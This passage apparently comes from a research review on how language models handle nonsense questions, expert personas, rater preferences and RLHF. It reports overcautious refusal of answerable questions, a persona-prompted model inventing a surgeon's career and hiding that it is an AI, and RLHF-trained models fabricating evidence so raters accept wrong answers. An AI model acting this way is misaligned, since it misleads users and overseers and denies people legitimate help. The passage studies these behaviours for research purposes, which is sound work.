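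The critique also argues that the benchmark confuses noticing nonsense with objecting to it. A keyword search found explicit recognition in 6% of the responses that the judges had marked as acceptance. Counting those as partial challenges would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 out of 2 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36, narrowing the gap only slightly. The search can miss recognition that a model doesn't put into words, but users wouldn't see that recognition either.

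Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, is also one of the three judges, alongside GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, so favouritism by that judge doesn't explain their lead. The GPT judge did favour its own developer's models, by 0.26 points. The judges agree about 80% of the time by Arena's count, while Ashita Orbis, using a stricter definition, finds split verdicts on 30% of responses.

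### Knowing when to answer

Every BullshitBench question is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by including questions that a model should answer. It tests models that answer from supplied documents, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. The researchers took questions that leading models had answered correctly and had language models introduce flaws into the questions or documents. For example, one question asked when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asked about "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the question could refer to either. Other changes were mild enough that a competent model should still answer.

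One study tested more than 30 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1. On tasks with several documents, even leading models correctly identified the reason to refuse less than half the time. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw, so a model that noticed a problem but misdescribed it would fail. Some models refused over 60% of the questions they could have answered, while others answered confidently when essential information was missing.

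A model given documents therefore still has to judge which questions it can answer. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that search reduces hallucinations but leaves the model with an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### What training can change

Models trained on large collections of human writing produce confident nonsense at different rates, so it isn't a fixed result of learning from text. Larger models tend to do better on BullshitBench, but size leaves much of the variation unexplained. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, clearly pushed back on 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, did so on 78%. Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger size nor longer reasoning improved refusals.

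Rates also changed quickly within one company's models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly pushed back on 43% of the questions, the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on over 70% and Sonnet 4.6 on 91%. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability, and Muhamed and colleagues conclude the same about refusing to answer from flawed documents. Training seems the most likely explanation for the change, although comparing released models can't show which part of it made the difference.

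Imitating a model that objects to nonsensical questions may not teach another model to do the same. Ashita Orbis compared two groups of models. The first came from developers that, according to Anthropic, had trained on large numbers of Claude's conversations, and the second had no known link to Claude. The groups averaged 0.65 and 0.66 out of 2, compared with 1.35 for Claude. The first group had only six entries, and the models differ in many other ways. Still, ordinary conversations probably contain few nonsensical questions, so training on them provides many examples of how Claude answers and few of when it objects.

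## What changes when a model is told to be an expert

Making a model better at rejecting nonsense takes further training, but most users can change only the prompt. Many start by giving the model a profession. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a [role]".

An expert persona is less closely tied to actual skill than Maia-2's chess ratings, which reflected real results. Nobody adds "You are an expert in biology" to the pages of training text that biologists have approved, so the text that usually follows such a sentence may be sound biology or may only be written in a biologist's style.

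### The early disagreement

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) describes studies from 2023 that reported benefits from giving a model a role. Xu and colleagues and Kong and colleagues found better reasoning on problems given without worked examples, and Salewski and colleagues found gains on particular tasks. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

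Some of the early results are hard to interpret. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying the version. Several, including Salewski and colleagues' paper, did not test the model without a persona. Without that comparison, a study can show that one role works better than another, but not that either works better than asking the question with no persona.

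### Knowledge tests and open-ended answers

Hu and colleagues suspected that the effect of telling a model to be an expert depends on the task. They tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write twelve personas. Eight were specialists, such as a mathematician and a software engineer. The others were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens.

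MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, tested knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. MT-Bench tested open-ended answers with ten tasks in each of eight categories, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10. With the longest personas, scores rose by 0.60 in science and engineering (STEM) and by 0.65 in extracting information from a text, but fell by 0.65 in coding.

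A persona can make a model fail a question it otherwise answers correctly. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, the model reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. With the mathematician persona, whose longer versions tell the model to double-check every calculation, it claimed that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" give less than 3. The judge gave the first answer 9 and the second 1.5.

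Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what models learn in fine-tuning, such as format, tone and refusing harmful requests, and interfere with what models learn in pre-training, such as facts. Consistent with this, a model given their longest description of a safety monitor refused 70.9% of 79 prompts designed to get around its safety training, up from 53.2%.

The full results are less consistent. The headline figures closely match those of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the other models vary widely. Hu and colleagues give these scores for five of the six, with each persona matched to the subject:

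| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, persona | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

MMLU accuracy fell in all five, but MT-Bench doesn't show a clear division between knowledge and style. Mistral's scores fell in every category, including writing and role play, where Hu and colleagues' account predicts gains. Qwen's extraction score rose by only 0.20 in these results, not 0.65. The coding scores come from ten tasks, with margins of 0.58 without the persona and 1.0 with it, so a drop of 0.65 could easily be noise.

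R1-Llama and R1-Qwen are small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Every persona, whatever its profession, raised the two models' average MT-Bench scores in reasoning, coding and STEM. R1-Llama's reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with the matching expert persona, and to an average of 6.24 across all twelve personas. Hu and colleagues suggest that any added context may trigger the kind of reasoning these models learned from R1. If so, most of the gain came from the extra text rather than the claim to expertise.

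### Answers that look more expert

Some of the gains may come from format. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen for an email requesting a supervisor's comments on a financial report. The email written without a persona asked for thoughts on the analysis and conclusions, and scored 7. When given the writer persona, the model added a subject line, a polite greeting and a numbered list of points to comment on, and scored 9. The list may help the supervisor, but writing it required no specialist knowledge.

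Judges can also reward such changes when the answer is worse. When Mistral marked its own answers one at a time, it rated the answer it gave as a mathematician above the plain one in 68 of 100 cases. But with that persona, the outside judge's scores for mathematics fell from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the model's preference for long, elaborate answers.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions under four conditions. One gave it no role, and another gave it a single line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The other two used one of 38 prepared role prompts, chosen in one condition by its similarity to the question and in the other by a second model from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored several qualities of each answer separately, out of 5, without being shown which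 condition produced it.

The overall averages were nearly equal, from 4.35 to 4.39, and the answers with no role scored highest. With roles chosen by the second model, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The single line had smaller effects, raising depth to 3.82 and lowering clarity to 4.72, with accuracy unchanged. The prepared prompts were designed to encourage specialist terms and framing, and the answers became longer and more technical, with more caveats.

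With roles chosen by the second model, average scores rose from 4.38 to 4.40 on requests for advice, such as one about three days of chest pain that got worse on the stairs. They fell from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. Average safety scores rose from 4.69 to 4.81. A more cautious answer may be valuable to someone with chest pain, so some of the change could be useful even if the model recalled nothing new. But the researchers created the questions and a model scored all the answers, so the study can't show that patients would be better off.

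### Expert criticism of scientific papers

A skilled peer reviewer must decide which problems in a paper matter most and then explain them. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) measured these two skills separately in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Google's Gemma3-27B reviewed 11,560 papers with an ordinary prompt based on the conference's instructions, and 600 of them again with an "expert" prompt. The expert prompt listed concerns of experienced reviewers, such as the importance of the research, alternative explanations and whether the evidence supports the claims. Any effect of the expert prompt may therefore come from these instructions rather than from a role.

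The researchers split each review into separate criticisms and questions, then scored each criticism for argument depth from 1 to 5. "The experiments are too narrow" scores 1 because it is only a claim. Adding that the experiments used two datasets raises it to 2, and explaining why two datasets can't support the paper's conclusion raises it to 3. A criticism that adds broader support for that reasoning scores 4, and one that deals with a counterargument scores 5.

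They also recorded whether each criticism was high-level, meaning that it concerned the paper's ideas, significance or limits rather than its facts and procedures. For each question, they measured how far it required the authors to connect different parts of the study, and whether it pointed towards a specific improvement.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
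| Argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| High-level criticisms | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| High-level criticisms with stated reasoning | 9% | 12% | 38% |
| Questions: connecting parts of the study (score) | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions: pointing to an improvement | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The expert prompt changed how the model argued much more than what it criticised. Although the prompt included an instruction to consider the importance of the research, the share of high-level criticisms rose by only three percentage points. The model already exceeded human reviewers on argument depth with the ordinary prompt, and the expert prompt widened this gap. The model also asked fewer questions that would help authors revise.

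Human reviewers are a comparison here, not a standard of quality, because they may leave out reasoning that is obvious to specialists but that authors might prefer to have spelled out. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, so well-argued criticisms of problems that don't exist could also produce a depth of 2.96.

The labels add another uncertainty, because Gemma produced both the reviews and the labels. Gemma agreed with a human on whether a criticism contained reasoning in 65% of 150 examples. Corrected for chance, its agreement score was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. Qwen3-32B scored 0.73. Most of the differences between human reviewers and the ordinary prompt had the same direction when Yang and colleagues changed the model that wrote or labelled the reviews.

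### Losses on factual questions

Format can't easily explain the drop on MMLU, because the model didn't have to write an answer. Hu and colleagues showed it five solved examples and a new question, then took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as its answer. They tentatively suggest that a persona makes the model follow instructions when it should be recalling facts.

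Longer personas lowered scores more, which gives this explanation some support. But labels of a few words already caused a loss of 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the longest personas, so the amount of extra text can't be the main cause. Hu and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal states, so their explanation is untested.

Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that there was another problem too. The persona may have pushed the model towards particular answer letters regardless of the question. Part of Llama's overall loss also came from removing its default instructions, because accuracy fell by 4.4 points when Hu and colleagues used an empty prompt instead.

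For social sciences and miscellaneous subjects, Hu and colleagues used a helpful assistant persona instead of an expert one. In the full results for Qwen, those subjects account for the entire drop in accuracy. Accuracy on STEM and the humanities is the same with or without the persona, although the paper's chart shows losses in all four groups. Llama's results are better evidence that real expert personas lower accuracy, since its STEM accuracy fell from 58.9% to 45.1% with the STEM expert.

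Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether details that have nothing to do with a task also affect accuracy. They gave nine models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, all with known answers. Besides expert personas, they tried twelve names and six favourite colours, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". A good model should ignore these, so they looked at the worst result:

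$$\text{robustness} = \min_{p}\big[\text{accuracy with } p - \text{accuracy with no persona}\big]$$

where $p$ runs over the names or the colours. A perfectly robust model scores zero. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, a name or colour significantly changed this score on 14% to 59% of tasks, nearly always for the worse. The worst of twelve names will look bad partly by chance, but names and colours also lowered accuracy in an analysis that covered all the tasks and models. A favourite colour did more harm on average than telling the model it had only a middle school education.

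Extra text about who the model is can therefore reduce accuracy even when it doesn't mention expertise. This supports the idea of interference, though not necessarily Hu and colleagues' version of it. Larger models were no more robust. An added instruction to ignore irrelevant details helped the two models with at least 70 billion parameters but not the smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. They had each model answer questions with and without a persona, then compare the two answers twice, in opposite orders. If the model preferred the persona's answer both times, they trained an add-on to produce that kind of answer without the persona. A switch turned the add-on off for questions where it was unlikely to help. For Qwen, the add-on was on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and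 the MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

### When a persona improves accuracy

In Gao and Wettig's experiment, a trivia site's web address made a model more accurate, so a short cue can bring out knowledge that a plain question doesn't. The best evidence that an expert persona can do the same comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because their tasks had known answers, so a judge's taste for style couldn't affect the scores.

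Their other two tests of a good persona concern this benefit. Expertise advantage is accuracy with a matching expert minus accuracy with no persona, and it should not be negative. Fidelity measures whether personas that should know more do better. It compares every pair of personas on a scale, such as level of education:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{pairs in the expected order} - \text{pairs in the reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

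With six levels of education there are 15 pairs. If 12 come out in the expected order and 3 in reverse, fidelity is 0.6.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Another model wrote some of the personas to fit each question, at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. The two narrower levels improved accuracy overall by a small but significant amount, while the improvement from the broadest was too small to distinguish from zero. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with the middle level improving accuracy on 37% of tasks and significantly lowering it on none. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with the narrowest personas, twice as many as it improved on.

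These gains may not come from the claim to expertise. A prompt telling a model that it is an expert in Minoan civilisation also identifies the topic of the question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test whether a prompt that only named the topic, such as "This question is about Minoan civilisation", would work equally well.

Matching the expert to the subject made surprisingly little difference. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added about 0.2 percentage points. One more step of specialisation added 0.8 points, and one more level of education added 0.7. The largest Llama and Gemma models' performance rose with the assigned education level on more than half of the tasks, while the Qwen models' mostly didn't. Some of this reflects models doing worse when asked to play someone who knows less, as Maia-2 does at a beginner's rating.

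Hu and colleagues found clear losses in accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly found no significant change with the same two models. The papers measured accuracy differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues let the model write a response and then extracted the answer, which would hide a bias towards certain answer letters if the model corrected it while writing. Their individual tasks had between 200 and 1,351 questions, too few to reliably detect a loss of a point or two. Both results are compatible with the view that telling a model to be an expert usually changes accuracy very little but occasionally causes large failures, depending on the model and the prompt.

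### An invented career

Patients have reason to trust a human specialist because of the specialist's training, but a model with an expert persona can invite the same trust without that training. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, how they acquired their knowledge, then asked three more questions about their reasoning and its limits. The personas were a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a classical musician and a small business owner.

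The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when given no persona or told to be an AI assistant, but in only 36.2% when given a professional persona. The share ranged from 24.0% for the neurosurgeon to 60.1% for the financial advisor. On the first question, models playing the neurosurgeon acknowledged it in only 3.8% of answers. Acknowledgment was more common in later answers, though this may be because the questions changed. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, found that fictional-character personas can fade over much longer conversations.

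One model playing the neurosurgeon said it had attended medical school, completed a six-year residency and performed thousands of operations over 25 years. In the same conversation, it admitted uncertainty and discussed its limitations. A user who trusts answers that admit doubt would see those admissions alongside a false account of how the model got its knowledge.

The model was partly doing as instructed, because the prompt had told it that it was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years' experience. Whoever wrote the prompt would not be misled, but a patient using an app built on it might never see the instruction. The questions didn't ask directly whether the speaker was an AI, so the study doesn't show how often models would deny being one if asked. Diep used only one wording for each persona, so the differences between professions may reflect the biographies in the prompts.

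Diep then changed the neurosurgeon prompt in a separate run, where models given the original wording acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, and telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The models could acknowledge being AI while playing the surgeon, but usually did so only when the prompt addressed the subject directly.

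Choosing a larger model would not have reliably solved the problem, because size explained little of the variation between models. The effect of the added sentence also varied. It raised the rate by more than 10 percentage points in twelve of the sixteen models, and by as much as 89.5 points in one, but lowered it by 8 points in another. Developers would need to test the sentence on the model and persona they plan to use.

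## What human raters and reward models prefer

A model playing a neurosurgeon can invent a career to go with the role, as Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly did for an actor in the early 1970s. They introduced him to psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory in the education of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. According to the statistics magazine Significance, he used phrases from a Scientific American article without conveying its meaning, and mixed them with confident references to unrelated topics. The audience asked many questions and accepted his answers. In a questionnaire afterwards, everyone agreed that he had stimulated their thinking, and 90% agreed that his material was well organised.

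Naftulin and colleagues published the results of the Michael Fox lecture in 1973. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post about the video, lists three audiences totaling 55 people. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) restates the researchers' hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is meaningless. The same possibility matters for RLHF because a model's training depends on what raters find satisfying.

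### What the audience thought it had learned

The questionnaire couldn't fully support that hypothesis. Walker points out, in a comment on how universities rate lecturers, that nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture. The study also didn't compare the lecture with an ordinary one or test what the audience had learned.

For *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed new groups of students the video of the original Doctor Fox lecture. They reversed the questionnaire in case students tended to agree with whatever it said, and tested whether the speaker's prestige or the students' unfamiliarity with game theory explained the ratings. Every group still rated the speaker highly. The students had enjoyed the lecture and their ratings reflected that, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned from it.

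In a 1975 experiment (abstract reprinted in Discover), 207 students watched lectures that varied in expressiveness and amount of content, then rated them and took a 26-question test. Their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the lectures were dull. But students also scored better on the test after expressive lectures, so the style that hid missing content seemed to help them learn.

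Later research casts doubt on that benefit. *A dissociation between engagement and learning* reports two experiments in which an enthusiastic instructor had at most a small and unreliable effect on recall. *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* reports that an expressive instructor impaired learning for students with the least prior knowledge.

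Some people are also easier to impress than others. *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) measured this in four studies with 1,018 people. Participants rated corporate statements for "business savvy" on a five-point scale (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*). Those who were more impressed by the empty statements tended to do worse on measures of leadership and workplace decision-making. Littrell's definition of corporate bullshit excludes professional terms that help colleagues communicate clearly (The Washington Times, 2026). The results are correlations, so they can't show that a taste for buzzwords causes bad decisions, but they suggest that the choice of raters affects how highly empty jargon scores.

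### Factual errors in assertive answers

Developers often ask raters for a single overall judgement of an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what goes into that judgement. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, and a separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusals of reasonable requests were associated with the largest drop in the overall score, while factual errors and distortions of the source material were associated with much smaller drops.

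Asking about each kind of error separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though its facts hadn't changed. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then look for errors that fit it.

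They next varied the style of the answers with instructions that the crowd workers couldn't see. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Two others were to use simple words and to use technical language. The researchers asked the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

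| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers, their lowest rate for any instruction, while the researchers found errors in 24.6%, almost their highest. Only about 60 answers were checked per instruction, so the researchers' figures of 20.3% and 24.6% differ by two or three answers, and authoritative answers may not contain more errors. The gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large to attribute to the small sample, although the researchers knew what they were testing and were not neutral judges.

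The uncertain answers are harder to interpret because the instruction changed more than their tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the figures above and report similar conclusions when they include them, but excluding them may also remove the harder requests. The remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. In one example, a model wrote that it didn't know much about making sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A better-controlled experiment would present the same claims in two tones. However, the same bias appears in the comparison between the authoritative answers and those written without an instruction, which doesn't involve the uncertain answers.

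Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. These models differ in many ways besides RLHF, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It does show that raters sometimes give modest-sounding answers high scores.

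### The penalty for hedging

Raters might favour confident answers because they like emphasis or because they dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at these possibilities separately by having a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies ("The answer is") averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86.

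Raters in the datasets used to train this reward model had similar but much weaker preferences. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

The models' wording changed in the same direction. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to indicate how certain they were, an original GPT-3 model and one fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. Comparing whole versions can't isolate the effect of the raters' preferences, but the reward scores make those preferences a plausible cause.

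Removing hedges can mislead readers as much as adding emphasis does. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

In longer versions of the game, other participants saw complete answers and learned after each decision whether it was right. When the agent gave five confident wrong answers early on, people made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds, even though the agent's wording was reliable by then. After five needlessly hedged right answers, they did so in 98% of the later rounds. Misplaced confidence therefore harmed later decisions more than needless hedging did, although hedging is what raters penalise.

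### From a slight preference to a habit

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference among raters into something a model does almost every time. The RLHF objective, which is the average score minus $\beta$ times the drift from a reference model, has an exact solution:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. In an invented example, raters prefer a plain version of an answer to a hedged one in 55 of 100 comparisons. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other, which here is $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.2$. Suppose the reference model writes the two versions equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05. After training, the odds of the plain version are

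$$e^{0.2/0.05} = e^{4} \approx 55 \text{ to } 1$$

so the model writes the plain version about 98% of the time. Nobody wanted hedges to disappear, and 45 of every 100 raters preferred the hedged version.

A reward model can also exaggerate the preference before this training begins. The OpenAssistant model scored plain replies 5.9 points higher than hedged ones on average. Under the usual interpretation, that gap predicts that raters would prefer the plain reply by about 360 to 1. The preference in the training comparisons was much weaker. This is only a rough comparison, because the training texts differed in many ways besides hedging, while the test replies were short and nearly identical.

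So far, the two versions have differed only in style. To see how style competes with substance, suppose the score is

$$\text{reward} = a \times \text{substance} + b \times \text{style}$$

where substance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and style is 1 for an assured tone and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$ and $b$ show how much each adds to the score. In a simple model where training adjusts the two separately, the speed at which the log-odds of each feature initially rise is proportional to

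$$\text{weight} \times p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is how often the model already produces that feature. The factor $p$ is there because the model learns from its own attempts, and training can't reinforce a right answer that the model never writes.

Say raters care ten times as much about substance, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. On a hard question, the model gives a right answer once in 1,000 attempts and sounds assured in half of them. Then

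$$\text{substance: } 1 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.001 \qquad \text{style: } 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

and style improves 25 times as fast. The penalty for drift favours style as well. Switching entirely to an assured tone adds only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ units of drift, because the model already uses it half the time, compared with about 6.9 units for right answers.

On an easier question, which the model answers correctly half the time, substance improves ten times as fast as style. We should therefore expect RLHF to improve real performance where a model already has some skill, and mainly presentation where it has very little.

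The weight $a$ also depends on whether raters can recognise a correct answer. If they can't, $a$ is close to zero no matter how much they care about the truth. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assured tone makes errors harder to notice, so training that increases $\text{style}$ may also reduce $a$.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what RLHF does when raters have limited time. They used a standard RLHF procedure to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare how often people approved of a model's work with how often it was right.

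RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained models invented or selected evidence to support wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong programs passed the simple tests people tried.

Wen and colleagues hadn't set out to train deceptive models. The results fit the formula, since a wrong answer that a rater accepts gets the same reward as a right one and may be easier to produce. The results are also stronger evidence than crowd workers' high ratings of ChatGPT imitations, because Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness on the same answers before and after RLHF. People would presumably have caught more of the errors with more time or better tools.

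### Style in model judges and its correction

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, both as reward models and as judges that grade finished answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one when the styles differ. Each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and lists. When the right answer had the plainer style, leading reward models preferred it 46.6% of the time on average, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

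Model judges also tend to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told the same GPT-4 model to be either brief or wordy, then had a judge compare its answers with a fixed set. It won 22.9% of comparisons when brief and 64.3% when wordy. To correct for this, they used a statistical model of how length affects the judge's verdict to estimate what the verdict would have been if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the judge's rankings of different models and rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

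Arena, which collects those human votes, introduced a similar correction in 2024. The correction estimates how much length, headings, lists and bold text affect votes, and removes those effects from each model's score. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped in the rankings after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

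These corrections cover only what their designers chose to count. A length adjustment, for example, doesn't penalize a wrong answer for its confident tone. It can also take away some of the credit an answer earned for substance, if the answer is longer because it covers a side effect that the other omits.

Developers can instead grade answers against written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences such criteria can capture. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including decisions to accept scientific papers, awards for short stories and votes on answers about mathematics. They then tried to predict the judgements in three ways: with computer programs, with written criteria that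 a language model applied, and with a model trained directly on the texts and judgements.

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the programs and written criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences that the directly trained model could predict. The share was lower for peer review and creative writing, at only 61% in some tasks. The researchers tried to exclude irrelevant influences, such as the time of day a text was posted, and found that the remaining preference often involved novelty, surprise or clear writing. The more weight they gave to the written criteria, the more of this remaining preference they lost.

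This counts against treating everything outside a checklist as bias. It doesn't show that the remaining preference favors accurate text, because a popular story or a highly cited paper can still contain mistakes. A checklist may suit a grader deciding whether a dose of aspirin is safe, but would probably work less well for judging whether an essay is original.

### A confident note from an authority

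A model judge may also read claims about who wrote an answer and how sure the writer is. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how such claims affect a model that is answering questions rather than grading. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B a set of 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven earlier attempts, and added a short note in favour of a wrong option. The note came from another participant, the session organiser or a professor of the subject, and was either assertive ("The answer is B") or hedged ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure").

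Attributing the note to the organiser or professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, and by about 25 if the note also gave a persuasive false argument. Assertive wording raised it by 16 points without the argument and 27 with it. The professor had almost the same effect as the organiser, so claiming expertise in the subject added little.

With no note, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. A hedged note from a participant, placed after the answer options, raised this to 6.6%, and an assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%. When the organiser's note included the false argument and came before the question, the model got 90.0% wrong.

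Not every model is this easy to sway. Ni cites a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In another study Ni cites, of 14 models, confident wording mattered but claims of expertise made little difference.

Ni also tested whether a model resists wrong notes better when its earlier reasoning is in context, using harder questions that the model sometimes got wrong. After a short wrong note, the model abandoned 27.6% of its correct answers without that reasoning in context and 1.9% with it. But the reasoning also made the model keep more of its mistakes. A short correct note fixed 80.2% of wrong answers without the reasoning and only 23.3% with it. This suggests having a model judge work out its own answer before it reads the one it has to grade. The judge would then probably be less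 likely to accept a wrong answer, but also less likely to correct its own mistakes.

### Style as evidence of quality

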